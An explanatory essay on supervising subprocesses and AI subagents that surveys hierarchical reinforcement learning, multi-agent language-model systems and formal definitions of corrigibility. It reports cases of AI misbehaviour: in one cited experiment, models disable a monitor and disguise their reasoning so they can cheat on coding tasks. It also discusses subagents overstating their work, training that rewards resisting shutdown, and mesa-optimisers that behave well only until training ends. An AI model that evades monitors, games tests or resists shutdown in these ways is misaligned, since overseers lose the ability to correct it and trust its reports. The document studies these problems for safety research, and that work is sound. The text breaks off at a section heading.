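The full method needs statistics about how programs of this kind usually improve, so it suits a subprocess that the parent has run many times before. It also assumes that the parent can tell how good the current solution is. Hansen and Zilberstein show why this can be difficult with two routing problems, whose shortest possible tours have lengths 100 and 250. A tour of length 260 would be terrible for the first problem but nearly perfect for the second, and a parent that hasn't solved the problem can't tell which case it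 is in. It might have to rely on an upper limit for the error instead. Unlike an anytime algorithm, a subagent that wants to keep running may also have a reason to make its work look better than it is.

### Charging for each change of plan

A program can also learn when to hand control back to its parent. The interruption theorem ignores the computation needed to compare continuing an option with choosing again. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) found in *When Waiting is not an Option* that when a program learned its own options under this assumption, the options shrank until each lasted a single step, leaving the parent to make every decision itself.

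They fixed this with a *deliberation cost*, η, which the program pays whenever it switches options. Without the charge, training makes option o more likely to end in state s wherever Q(s, o), the value of continuing, is less than V(s), the value of choosing again. With the charge, this happens only where

Q(s, o) + η < V(s),

so choosing again has to be better by more than η.

One of their tests used Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers as much of a grid as possible while avoiding enemies. With the charge, the program stuck with an option for long stretches and ended it mostly at intersections, where there was something to decide. Its scores improved too. In the version of the method that counts only the immediate charge, a charge of 0.02 worked best:

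| Game | No charge | Charge of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 512 | 880 |
| Asterix | 1,950 | 5,400 |
| Breakout | 395 | 430 |
| Hero | 2,625 | 20,100 |

The penalty for interrupting has to be about the right size, though. Raising it to 0.03 lowered all four scores, and in a version that also counts future penalties, the program scored 0 in Hero with a penalty of 0.005. The results are good evidence that interrupting less can help, but they vary too much to suggest a general rule for how much less.

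The program still checks every state. Each option includes a small learned rule that decides when to end it, and the program avoids the harder work of choosing a new option until then. Harb and colleagues assume that running an option takes little computation until it ends. The ending rule is trained on the reward of the whole program, so no option learns to keep control for its own benefit. A subagent with its own goal might well do so, which makes it risky for a parent to let the subagent decide when to stop.

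### Managers who don't see the details

Dayan and Hinton (1993), in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, built a system with several levels of managers who, by design, do not watch their sub-managers work. Each manager sets a task for the sub-manager below and rewards it for completing the task, and only the lowest level moves.

"Feudal Reinforcement Learning" describes a hierarchy of managers and sub-managers built on two principles. Under *reward hiding*, a sub-manager is rewarded for doing what its manager asked, even if the order was a mistake, and gets nothing if it fails to do so but happens to achieve the manager's own goal. Under *information hiding*, a manager has only as much information about the state of the world as it needs to choose tasks, and a sub-manager isn't given the reason for its task. After giving an order, a manager regains control only when something has changed at its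 own level of detail.

Dayan and Hinton tested this in a maze of 32 × 32 squares, which they divided into quarters, each quarter into quarters, and so on. A manager in the middle of the hierarchy could order a move north, south, east or west into another region, or a search of the current one. At first the system was slower than an ordinary one-level program, partly because many of its moves didn't carry out the orders. Later it learned to reach the goal much faster, because a high-level manager could send it straight to a promising region. The same thing happened after they moved the goal. They warn that they made little effort to tune either program, so the size of the advantage isn't very informative.

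This is more hands-off than Harms's proposal. A manager can change what its sub-manager does by giving a new order, but it can't interrupt the current one. This works in the maze because a manager can always detect whether the program has entered a new region, and no sub-manager can falsify this. But a sub-manager that circled inside one region would keep control indefinitely, unless a time limit stopped it, which wouldn't require any watching.

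Hiding details also has drawbacks. At one spot in the maze, the boundaries between regions lead the trained system to head north when south would be better. Dayan and Hinton were more worried that what happens next can depend on details a manager doesn't see, which can make a task impossible to solve. For example, a manager that knows only which quarter of the maze the program is in may not know which side of a wall it is on. They considered telling a sub-manager about the higher-level task, so that it could bypass its manager when this would help. But if every sub-manager knew everything, each would face a problem as large as the whole maze.

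### Subprocesses that stop and ask

If a subprocess stops and asks its parent whenever a plan looks abnormal, as Harms suggests, the parent doesn't have to monitor it for problems but must respond when it asks.

Take the plan from the previous section that is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 2, and an instant, correct answer from the parent would raise this to 6. Now suppose that the subprocess waits for an hour, which costs 1, and that an answer arrives with probability p. If it gives up the plan when no answer comes, asking is worth 6p − 1, which is better than acting immediately only when p is above 1/2. If it goes ahead when no answer comes, asking is worth

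6p + 2(1 − p) − 1 = 4p + 1,

so p only has to be above 1/4. Going ahead is the better default for this plan. It would be a terrible default for a plan that might do enormous and permanent damage, and those are the plans a subprocess most needs to ask about.

An earlier assistant called LookOut could act, do nothing, or ask its user. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) criticises its design for not considering that the user might fail to answer in time. The best strategy depends on how much harm a delay does, so a method that treats delay as harmless may not suit a system in which other agents depend on the result. A parent process that is short of time is likely to answer its subprocesses slowly.

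The subprocess also has to detect that something is abnormal. If the fault is in its sense of what is normal, it will carry on without asking. Trusting a subprocess instead of watching it has the same weakness, so a parent that relies on questions should still check occasionally.

### What overruling does to initiative

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. A superior may have the right to reject any proposal, but if she knows much less than her subordinate, she will usually approve what he suggests. He then has real authority without formal authority.

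In their model, the superior finds out which project she would like best with probability E, and the subordinate finds out which he would like best with probability e. Both probabilities depend on effort. If she knows, she chooses her own favourite. If only he knows, she approves his. Let b be what his favourite project is worth to him, and g′(e) the cost to him of slightly more effort. He tries harder until

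(1 − E) × b = g′(e).

The more likely she is to overrule him, the less he gains from knowing anything, so he puts in less effort.

This can make occasional supervision worse than none. Suppose her favourite project is worth 10 to her and his is worth 8 to her. Let b be 1 and his cost of effort e²/2, so that e = 1 − E. Before subtracting the cost of her own effort, she can expect

10E + 8(1 − E)².

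If the superior never investigates, she gets 8. If she finds out half of the time, she gets 7, because her subordinate's effort falls by half. She has to find out more than 75% of the time to get more than 8. Being too busy to investigate can therefore be an advantage, and Aghion and Tirole conclude that, in a sense, the best organisations are always overloaded.

This seems to contradict the calculation in which the parent should look every 5 hours, but the parent is looking for different things in the two cases. Aghion and Tirole note that in ordinary models of monitoring, both sides know in advance what counts as misconduct, such as embezzlement or cheating on taxes, and closer monitoring improves behaviour. In their own model, the superior redoes the subordinate's thinking and may replace his choice with hers. A parent could probably check that the coffee process isn't sabotaging the tea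 without discouraging it from comparing coffee shops, but there is little point in comparing six shops if the parent is going to pick one anyway.

This may not apply to subprocesses. The subordinate works hard because he wants his favourite project to be chosen, but a search program does the same amount of work whether or not anyone uses its results. The effect is more plausible for a trained subagent. If training rewards the subagent only when its parent adopts a proposal, and the parent often ignores its proposals, it may learn to put less effort into making them.

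Aghion and Tirole also describe an arrangement very close to Harms's. Under *contingent delegation*, the subordinate starts a project without approval, and the superior can stop it later at a loss. The superior will do this only if enough is at stake, so the subordinate keeps more initiative than if he needed permission, and she keeps more control than if she had given up the right to decide. The earlier calculations treated this loss as just a drawback, but here it is useful because it assures him that she won't interfere over trifles.

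In their model, a well-informed superior overrules her subordinate more often. If the subordinate's interests differ enough from hers, he does better by keeping information from her, although he would have shared it if the decision had been his. A parent that relies on reports would therefore get the least informative ones from the subagents whose goals differ most from its own.

### Language models that direct other language models

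Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product in which one language model manages several others. A lead agent receives a question, makes a plan, and starts subagents that search for different parts of the answer at the same time. When they finish, it combines their findings and decides whether to start more.

The lead agent waits for each group of subagents to finish and can't stop or redirect them while they are running. Anthropic says this means the lead agent "can't steer subagents", the subagents can't coordinate, and one slow search can hold up the entire system. The lead agent can change course only between rounds, by giving new subagents different tasks.

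The system was still useful, which is a counterexample to the idea that a parent must be able to interrupt its subagents at every moment. On Anthropic's internal test of research tasks, a lead agent with subagents did 90.2% better than a single agent using the same model as the lead. It also used about 15 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about 4 times as many. Anthropic built and tested the system itself, so the size of the improvement is somewhat uncertain.

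Some early versions started 50 subagents for a simple question or searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist. In others, agents distracted each other with too many updates. Vague instructions also led to wasted work. When the lead agent asked for research on the semiconductor shortage, one subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

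Anthropic dealt with this mainly through better instructions. The lead agent now gives each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and clear task boundaries. It also has rules about effort, such as using one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, or two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison. These instructions partly replace an off-switch, since a subagent that follows them stops by itself. The risk is also limited because a subagent that only reads web pages can waste time and tokens but can't do much permanent damage. Anthropic still wanted agents to work without waiting for each other, and expected the gains to justify the extra difficulty of coordinating them and containing errors.

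Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, offers more control. Its 2026 documentation distinguishes subagents, which return a result to the main agent, from *agent teams*, whose members message each other and share a task list. The user can also open a running teammate's transcript and message that teammate directly to redirect it before it finishes. Teams use more tokens because each teammate is a separate copy of the model, so Anthropic recommends them for complex work that needs discussion, and subagents for focused tasks where only the result matters.

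A lead agent needs some cooperation from a teammate to shut it down. In a developer's guide on alexop.dev, the lead sends a shutdown request, and the teammate replies with a field named "approve". The field is set to "true" in the guide's example, but its existence suggests that a teammate can also reject the request. The lead removes the team's files only after every member has shut down.

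## Whether such a subprocess is corrigible

A teammate that approves every shutdown request lets its lead agent stop it. Whether this also makes the teammate corrigible depends on the definition, and published definitions differ widely in how much they require. Most of them describe an AI and the people who oversee it, so applying them to a coffee process means treating the caffeine process as the overseer.

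### The 2015 desiderata

Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong gave "corrigible" its technical meaning in their 2015 paper *Corrigibility*. They wanted an agent that tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or switch it off, and it must not manipulate or deceive them. If a safety measure such as the shutdown button breaks, the agent should repair it or at least tell the programmers. It must also preserve their ability to correct it, even as it creates new subsystems or changes itself.

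For their mathematical work they used a shorter list. The agent should:

1. shut down when the programmers properly ask;
2. not try to prevent its own shutdown;
3. not try to cause its own shutdown;
4. not create new agents that are incorrigible;
5. otherwise pursue its goal.

A coffee process that met these conditions would turn back when the caffeine process called. It wouldn't switch off its phone to avoid the call, or break a mug to provoke one. It also wouldn't send someone else for the coffee with instructions to ignore all calls.

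The shorter list leaves out honesty and the duty to report broken safeguards. This makes little difference if the only problem is stopping an agent, but a parent process that relies on reports from its subprocesses needs them to have both.

### Making a process indifferent to the button

*Utility indifference*, which Armstrong had proposed earlier, tries to meet the desiderata by compensating the agent for a shutdown. Let U_N be the agent's score for its normal goal and U_S its score for shutting down properly. The agent receives U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S + θ if somebody does, where

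θ = E[U_N | not pressed] − E[U_S | pressed].

If coffee is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 0, the compensation is 10. The coffee process then gets 10 either way, so it has no reason to avoid the call.

The amount has to be exactly right, because at 9 the process would prefer to avoid the call, and at 11 it would try to provoke one. *Simplifying Corrigibility* calls this the fragility of a "knife-edge solution".

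The formula also rewards the process for making a shutdown coincide with bad news. Suppose the coffee shop is closed half the time, so the process expects only 5. If it can arrange for the call to come exactly when the shop is closed, every trip without a call succeeds. The compensation then rises to 10, and the process expects 10 whether the shop is open or not. It has gained by causing its own shutdown, which the desiderata forbid.

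The most important objection here is that an indifferent process can be willing to stop while its subprocesses carry on. Such a process plans as though nobody will press the button, because a press doesn't change what it expects. If it starts a new agent as a subprocess, it has no reason to make that agent stop when the button is pressed, and will leave out that feature if doing so saves any effort. According to *Simplifying Corrigibility*, this problem was largely why the 2015 paper rejected the approach.

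### Wanting the parent to stay in control

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a much broader kind of corrigibility in a 2017 essay, also called *Corrigibility*. He wants an AI that helps its overseers find out whether they built the right AI, correct their mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing and keep control of their resources. He expects an AI to do this if it acts on its overseers' short-term preferences, since these usually include being able to correct it. Such an AI switches off because its overseers want it off, so nobody has to calculate compensation.

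Harms doubts that this would hold if the AI were mistaken about what people want. The coffee process might mostly understand the caffeine process but wrongly believe that the caffeine process wants strong coffee above everything else. If the coffee process reveals this belief, the caffeine process will correct it, and there will be less strong coffee. The coffee process would therefore have a reason to resist correction on the point where it is wrong.

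*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes making corrigibility an agent's only goal. The agent would aim solely to empower its principal to guide, correct and control it. It would accept shutdown and changes to its goals without resistance, not protect its current objectives, and volunteer information about its reasoning and possible flaws. It would ask for advice before irreversible or ambiguous decisions. Its actions should also be "easy to reverse and abort", which requires plans that can be aborted as well as a willingness to stop.

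A coffee process of this kind would fetch coffee only because the caffeine process instructed it to, and would have no reason to continue once it received a different instruction. Harms thinks adding a second goal is a mistake, because the agent may defend that goal against correction. Such a process fits the distinction between terminal and instrumental goals well, since its subgoal stays instrumental and only its deference is terminal.

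But this deference conflicts with some of the initiative a busy parent would want. In one of Potham and Harms's examples, the principal tells an agent to throw away all the food in the pantry, and the agent gives the tinned food to a food bank. They classify this as not corrigible, because the agent is pursuing something other than its principal's control. By the same standard, a coffee process that finds the machine broken should report the problem and ask, rather than make tea on its own initiative, even if tea would serve the caffeine process's goal. A corrigible subprocess can therefore safely forward-check against the parent's goal only if it uses the result to raise a question, which takes up the parent's time.

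Harms gives a higher-stakes example in which an action has a 60% chance of being worth +100 to the principal and a 40% chance of causing an irreversible mistake worth −100. The agent has no time to ask. The action is worth +20 on average, so an agent that simply served its principal's preferences might take it, but Harms expects a corrigible agent to do nothing. A parent that cared only about averages would prefer the agent that acts.

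He also acknowledges that a purely corrigible agent could be tiresome. In one of his stories, a servant half-follows her master around the house while he tries to relax, because he can correct her only if he pays attention. She leaves him in peace once he explains that he needs rest in order to correct her well. This is close to the opposite of avoiding babysitting. The master can tell her to be quieter, but he has to think of it and then spend time explaining how quiet he wants her to be.

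Potham and Harms report no experiments. They propose training models with 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters and testing whether new instructions reliably override old ones. Their list is therefore a design target and isn't evidence that training would produce such a model.

### Cutting the definition down

Rubi Hudson, a researcher at the University of Toronto, argues in *Simplifying Corrigibility* that even the shorter 2015 list is too long. For Hudson, the only essential item is that the agent doesn't try to prevent its own shutdown. Hudson counts a change of goal as a shutdown too, since it has the same effect as switching the agent off and replacing it with another.

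The other items are then unnecessary. Pursuing a goal is what the agent does when nobody is correcting it. If people have a way to request a shutdown, an agent that doesn't resist will shut down when asked. The rule against causing one's own shutdown is about usefulness and may be too strict, because people would sometimes like a faulty agent to ask them to switch it off.

Removing the rule about new agents is the controversial change. Hudson would replace it with a general preference for outcomes that have little impact and are easy to reverse. Hudson agrees that it would be disastrous for a corrigible AI to create an incorrigible one, but it would be comparably bad for the AI to steer a huge asteroid into the Earth or remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, and nobody would call those failures of corrigibility. They are failures of *safe exploration*, which means trying things out without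 causing serious or permanent damage.

Hudson sets non-resistance apart from everything else because a ranking of final outcomes can't straightforwardly capture it. Such a ranking can put reversible outcomes above irreversible ones, so designers could include reversibility in the goal and work separately on the harder problem of non-resistance.

A commenter objected that the 2015 paper also rules out manipulation. Hudson replied that manipulating people would have drastic and permanent effects, so safe exploration covers it. The commenter then asked how anyone looking at the physical universe in a hundred years could tell whether a particular person was manipulated in 2032. Hudson accepted that the tools for specifying low-impact behaviour don't exist yet.

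Another commenter questioned whether a ranking of final outcomes was the right test, since it is easy to train a robot to do backflips even though the final state of the world doesn't show how many it has done. So a goal that depends on history isn't necessarily hard to teach. Hudson answered that the robot learns only some kinds of backflip, whereas an AI that avoids only some kinds of manipulation is still dangerous. This is a good reply, but it gives up part of the original argument. The difficulty now comes from having to cover every case, which makes avoiding manipulation hard whether or not one calls it corrigibility.

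Treating helpers as a matter of safe exploration has the advantage that a coffee process doesn't have to check whether an egg timer is corrigible, since an egg timer can't do much harm. However, starting a capable helper can look like a very small change to the world. To recognise it as high-impact, the process has to predict what the helper will do later, including whether anyone will be able to stop it. The process therefore still has to answer the question that Hudson removed from the definition, now as part of measuring impact.

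### Rewarding a process as if it had refused

Hudson (2026) later turned the narrow definition into a method in *Corrigibility Transformation*. Under the paper's definition, a goal is corrigible if making it immune to updates would never change which actions are best. An update is a change of goal or a shutdown that arrives through a designated channel. If the coffee process would act exactly the same knowing that calls could never change its goal, it isn't doing anything to avoid the calls.

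The method first gives the process a way to refuse updates that costs nothing. It then rewards each action according to how well that action would have served the original goal if the process had refused, plus a small bonus δ for accepting:

reward = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ × (1 if it accepts, 0 if it refuses).

Here Q(s, a, refuse) is the total value the original goal could expect from taking action a in state s and refusing updates.

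Suppose coffee is worth 10, there is a 50% chance that the caffeine process calls the coffee process back, and switching off the phone costs 1. With a bonus of 0.1, the values are:

| What the coffee process does | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the phone on and ignores calls | 10 | 10 |
| Leaves the phone on and obeys calls | 5 | 10.1 |
| Switches the phone off, ignoring any call that gets through | 9 | 9 |
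| Switches the phone off, obeying any call that gets through | 9 | 9.1 |

With the original goal, the process ignores calls. If its parent only banned ignoring calls, the process would switch off the phone, because that scores 9 and leaving it on and obeying scores 5. With the transformed goal, it leaves the phone on and obeys.

The process must also be myopic, meaning that it optimizes only the reward for its current choice. Otherwise it might avoid a shutdown to collect more rewards later. It can still plan a sensible route, because the prediction Q already accounts for the future. Hudson presented *Corrigibility Transformation* at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, and the conference summary describes the method as replacing one training signal with another.

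Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible for any original goal that doesn't include its own survival as an end in itself. Until somebody requests an update, an agent with the transformed goal also performs as well as one with the original, provided that the results of an action don't depend on which goal the agent has. No other corrigible goal leads to better performance.

The transformed goal is also *interruptible*, so the process doesn't change its behaviour to avoid an interruption in the middle of an action. Hudson shows that if an agent can always slightly vary an action in a way that makes an interruption more likely, any interruptible goal has to reward the choice of action regardless of what happens next. An interruptible process that fetches coffee would therefore have to get its reward before it sets off, for choosing well, rather than only once there is coffee in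 the cup. So Harms's requirement that a parent be able to abort its subprocesses seems to favour subprocesses that don't aim directly at outcomes.

Hudson extends the basic method to cover helpers. The extension penalises any action that creates an agent that isn't corrigible in the same way, by more than the action could gain. It also lets the process refuse updates to its helpers without penalty, and rewards it as if it had refused them. The proof assumes a known list of actions that create such agents. Hudson doesn't define in general what counts as creating an agent, but suggests that in the short term the list could contain actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal.

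Hudson also tested the idea on three language models, using programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. Hudson told the models that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down before they could answer if it detected intent to cheat. When also told that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73.4% of the time. When their instructions described the transformed goal instead, the rate fell to 1.0%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3% to 0.1%.

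The models still cheated 92.2% of the time with the transformed goal, compared with 87.0% with the ordinary goal and the same opportunity to disable the monitor. Hudson intended this, because the method keeps the original goal and only removes the attempts to avoid shutdown. The models therefore still need a monitor. It caught almost all of the cheating, and without it a model that accepts shutdown would have cheated just as readily. The experiment also changed only the models' instructions, so it provides little evidence about whether training could make the acceptance of shutdown last.

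### Ignoring how long the run will be

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes training agents to have *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories* (POST). A trajectory is everything that happens in a run. Such an agent can prefer good coffee to bad coffee if both runs last twenty minutes, but it has no preference between a twenty-minute run and a five-minute one.

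In a paper last revised in July 2026, Thornley proves that POST and some other conditions together imply *Neutrality+*, which means that the agent maximises expected utility but ignores how likely each run length is. Suppose a full run of the coffee process produces coffee worth 10, and a short one produces nothing. The process can switch off its phone, which lowers the chance of an early shutdown from 50% to 10% but also lowers the value of the outcome by 1. An ordinary agent expects 0.5 × 10 = 5 with the phone on and 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 1 = 8 with it off, so it switches the phone off. An agent with Neutrality+ compares runs of the same length. Switching the phone off makes a short run worth −1 instead of 0 and a full run worth 9 instead of 10, so the agent leaves it on.

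Hudson objects that this agent would treat a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were guaranteed. Suppose a stop order fails once in a million times. The coffee process can use its last moment to put the milk away, worth 1 if it stops, or to set out cups, worth 5 if it keeps running. Almost any person would put the milk away, but an agent that gives equal weight to stopping and continuing would set out the cups. This wouldn't prevent the shutdown, but the agent might keep preparing for a future that its parent has almost certainly cancelled. Hudson adds that ignoring these probabilities can make the agent less useful.

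POST is also narrower than Harms's claim, because changing a subprocess's goal may not change how long it runs. A process that gets coffee might have no preference between running for five minutes and running for twenty, and still strongly prefer twenty minutes of getting coffee to twenty minutes of getting tea. Treating a change of goal as the end of one run and the start of another, as Hudson does, could fix this, but the agent would have to learn to count runs the same way.

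### Safety objectives in strict order

Nayebi starts from an impossibility result about agents that only maximise their discounted total reward. No single reward function can make such an agent meet all five desiderata in every environment that contains an off-switch, a way for the agent to permanently replace its reward with a much larger one, and catastrophes that the reward function scores as good. These environments are demanding, and a subprocess with no access to its own reward would not face all of these problems.

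Nayebi's solution is an assistant that always waits for permission. Its objective combines five separate scores: deference, keeping the off-switch working, truthfulness, avoiding side effects, and the task. The weights decrease in that order, with gaps large enough to preserve the order of priority. For example, let the weights be 10, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and let the task be worth between −1 and 1. Waiting for permission scores +10 and acting without it scores −10, a difference of 20. The other scores together can change the total by at most 5 + 8 + 3 + 2 = 18, so the assistant waits.

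Nayebi proves that, in a one-step game, every optimal assistant with suitable weights waits whenever it can, leaves the off-switch working, tells the truth and avoids side effects, and then does the task as well as these rules allow. This covers every rule on the shorter 2015 list except the one about new agents, which makes sense only over several steps.

For longer games, Nayebi requires every agent that the assistant starts to meet the same shutdown conditions, and ensures this by having each new agent inherit the five scores. Nayebi then proves an upper bound on the probability that the assistant will ever act without approval, lie or take an irreversible step, even if it has learned its objectives slightly wrong and plans imperfectly. A parent that writes its own subprocesses could do something similar to this inheritance by copying its rules into each one.

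The conditions are stricter than they look. Let γ be how much the assistant values a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. The theorem requires each safety margin to be larger than

2M × γ / (1 − γ),

where M is roughly the sum of the weights. The margin for avoiding side effects is smaller than that score's own weight, and M is more than four times that weight, because the three scores above it all weigh more. Hence γ / (1 − γ) must be below 1/8, and γ below 1/9. An assistant covered by the theorem values the next step less than a ninth as much as the present one.

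The limit on failures also multiplies the assistant's errors by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term per step. With γ below 1/9, this factor is more than 435 million after ten steps. The theorem therefore guarantees almost nothing beyond the first few steps unless the errors are tiny compared with the safety margins.

Nayebi also considers an agent whose values somebody has overwritten. No program can decide, for every such agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules, though checking a limited number of steps is feasible. This difficulty, which also arose with parts that nobody can read, is a reason to start a new subprocess rather than trust one that an outsider has modified.

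### What each definition asks of the part

The definitions agree much more about stopping than about leaving a subprocess alone.

| Definition | Stop | Modify | Leave unwatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 desiderata | Shut down when asked; neither prevent nor cause it | Tolerate changes (longer list) | No deception or manipulation; repair or report broken safeguards (longer list) |
| Christiano's disposition | Stop because the overseer wants it | Help find and correct mistakes | Keep the overseer informed |
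| Corrigibility as the only goal | Stop without protest; keep plans abortable | Accept changes and point out flaws | Volunteer information; ask before irreversible or ambiguous steps |
| Non-resistance alone | Don't resist | Don't resist | Nothing; safe exploration is separate |
| Corrigibility transformation | Accept, even in the middle of an action | Accept through designated channels | Nothing except not hiding to avoid updates |
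| POST with Neutrality+ | Don't pay to change the chance of shutdown | Nothing directly | Nothing |
| Ordered safety objectives | Obey, and keep the switch working | No duty to accept changes | Tell the truth and avoid side effects, but ask before every action |

Stopping and modifying a subprocess correspond fairly well to shutting down an AI and changing its goals. A subprocess that resists neither is corrigible by Hudson's narrow definition, and its parent can use both powers. Modification fits Nayebi's design less well, because Nayebi suggests penalising the assistant if it gets a human to change its values. Potham and Harms's model would point out a flaw in its values so that its principal could fix it, but Nayebi's assistant might be penalised for doing so.

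At least when a subprocess could do real harm, leaving it unsupervised requires that it be honest, not manipulate, and raise problems without being asked. The parent's power to stop it doesn't ensure any of this. Hudson mentions Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt's proposal that a corrigible agent should keep people informed enough to know when to shut it down, but leaves this to the agent's original goal.

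Corrigibility also doesn't guarantee less babysitting. Nayebi's assistant satisfies one of the most demanding definitions, yet it needs approval for everything it does. An egg timer hardly needs watching, though it has no disposition at all. Harms's phrase about babysitting therefore describes a property that overlaps with corrigibility but isn't part of it. A parent process can supervise a subprocess less if the subprocess is honest and can tell which questions are worth asking, or if it can't do much damage.

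In the 2025 discussion, Harms narrowed his claim and allowed that a well-constructed subprocess might lack some properties of corrigibility, such as myopia. The formal results suggest that corrigibility may require myopia. Hudson's method requires it, and Nayebi's theorem for longer games nearly does. Thornley's proposal doesn't require it in the same way, but it covers only shutdown. A subprocess that plans far ahead for its own goal and still accepts every stop and change would often be useful to a parent process, but none of these proofs provides one.

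It also matters whom the subprocess obeys. Harms's claim about subcognition needs the coffee process to obey the caffeine process. The 2015 rule about new agents protects the programmers' ability to stop the parent and everything it has started. A subprocess that obeys only its parent could do so perfectly and still break that rule, because once the programmers have switched off the parent, the subprocess will obey nobody. In one of Harms's stories, a corrigible servant makes copies of herself to build a factory, and she tests each copy to make sure it is corrigible to her master. If the master dies without naming a successor, she finishes her current order and then shuts herself down.

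## Whether the arrangement lasts when the subprocess is the stronger

A hand obeys its owner partly because it makes no plans and wouldn't survive long by itself. Harms accepts that an agent won't want to build itself disobedient limbs, but he thinks the main question is whether an AI can stay like a limb "even as it becomes vastly more powerful than the supervising process". The servant who tests each copy of herself before putting it to work can't test what a copy would be like if it were far cleverer than her.

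Greater strength raises the standard that a subprocess has to meet, even if its character stays the same. Let p be the probability that a subprocess is secretly unwilling to stop, s the probability that its parent can stop it anyway, and L the damage if the parent can't. The expected loss is

p × (1 − s) × L.

With p = 0.01, s = 0.9 and L = 100, the expected loss is 0.1, which the parent may hardly notice. If the subprocess becomes so capable that the parent can't stop it by force (s = 0) and it could do damage of 10,000 (L = 10,000), the expected loss rises to 100. To bring it back to 0.1, p would have to fall to one in 100,000.

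### Robustness to relative scale

*Robustness to Scale* (Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes three ways a design can depend on an AI's capability. A design is robust to scaling up if it still works when the AI gets better at optimising, and robust to scaling down if it fails safely when the AI is weaker than expected. It is robust to *relative scale* if it doesn't rely on the AI's parts being about equally powerful.

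In the piece for MIRI that includes the stair-builder, Demski and Garrabrant illustrate relative scale with generative adversarial networks, which are pairs of neural networks that learn by competing. The first might produce fake photographs while the second tries to distinguish them from real ones. If the second gets good enough to catch every fake, the first gets no information about which of its attempts came closest, so it stops learning.

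A parent that approves or rejects the plans of a much cleverer subprocess could likewise lose the ability to tell when to stop it, even though the off-switch may still work and the subprocess may still be willing to stop. In the earlier example of a plan worth +10 or −10, a parent that was wrong more than 40% of the time did better to leave the subprocess alone. As the plans get harder to follow, the parent's error rate approaches 50%.

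Demski and Garrabrant conclude that an agent with intelligent parts shouldn't rely on outsmarting them without "a strong account of why this is always possible". They don't treat a lack of robustness as fatal, and Garrabrant allows that people might build an AI without it, provided they realise they are doing so.

One commenter on *Robustness to Scale* was ambivalent about the requirement because strong empirical evidence is often available instead. Relying on such evidence is reasonable when a subprocess's abilities don't change, as with a route planner that someone can test once. The evidence helps much less when the subprocess keeps learning, as in Harms's question, because the measurements go out of date.

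A weaker parent could also rely on work being easier to check than to do, as with the sudoku. In the discussion of Wentworth and Lorell's post, one person was optimistic about checking AI systems' research on alignment, while another thought that anyone who assumed checking was easier than doing the research had nothing to contribute. Each view probably fits some tasks, since a staircase is easy to inspect but a plan for running a country for fifty years is hard to assess.

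The other approach is to make the parts cooperative enough that their strength doesn't matter. A comment on *Robustness to Scaling Down More Important Than I Thought* describes the aim as building parts that keep to their purposes and cooperate when someone corrects those purposes. This is close to corrigibility, and the approach works only if the builder can produce such parts.

### Optimisers that nobody designed

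A search can produce a strong subprocess without anyone intending it. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an *optimiser* if it internally searches through possibilities for ones that score well on some objective. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Training a neural network is also a search. If the resulting network runs a search itself, they call the training process the *base optimiser* and the network a *mesa-optimiser*.

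A process and its subprocess can have different objectives. Suppose someone trains a program to reach the doors in a series of mazes, and all the doors happen to be red. The program might learn to look for doors or to look for red things, and nobody could tell which during training. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, a program that had learned to look for red things would still navigate skilfully, but to the furniture instead of the doors.

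Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimiser" to mean the network itself, not a subagent inside it, and they generally think of the base optimiser as a simple algorithm that doesn't choose to create anything. So their theory doesn't directly describe a caffeine process starting a coffee process, though they say some of it also applies when an agent creates a subagent. The theory applies best where the parent finds its subprocesses by trial and error.

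Their example is evolution. To a first approximation, evolution selects organisms for passing on their genes. Most organisms, such as plants, follow habits that evolution has already selected, but humans make plans. Most humans don't care how common their genes are, and some decide not to have children. Demski and Garrabrant add that some people understand evolution and even manipulate it.

Evolution has only one of the powers in Harms's sentence, the ability to leave its product alone. It can't interrupt someone halfway through a decision or give them a new goal. It can only change which genes are common, over many generations, and people can invent computers much faster than that.

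Human evolution shows fairly well what can happen to a parent process that can't correct a strong subprocess. It is weaker evidence about a parent that tries to keep control, because evolution has no foresight and didn't select humans for willingness to stop. Hubinger and colleagues themselves don't expect the analogy to survive "intense scrutiny".

Harms thinks the comparison applies to current AI. In an interview with Wilbin, he says that training aims at various human goals but, in virtually every run, also rewards models for persisting, acquiring resources and not being shut down. This might happen because a program that stops halfway through a task usually earns no reward. If he is right, training works against the disposition to stop, and the effect would get worse as tasks get longer.

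A capable mesa-optimiser might also discover that it is in training. Demski and Garrabrant describe one that does well on the base objective only so that the search keeps it, and changes its behaviour once it sees signs that training is over. Testers could simulate the end of training many times to see what it does. But machine learning normally aims for good average results, and a mesa-optimiser that behaves well in all but one of a million situations has an almost perfect average, even if the exception is the moment when its parent can no longer stop it.

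### A mind made of equals

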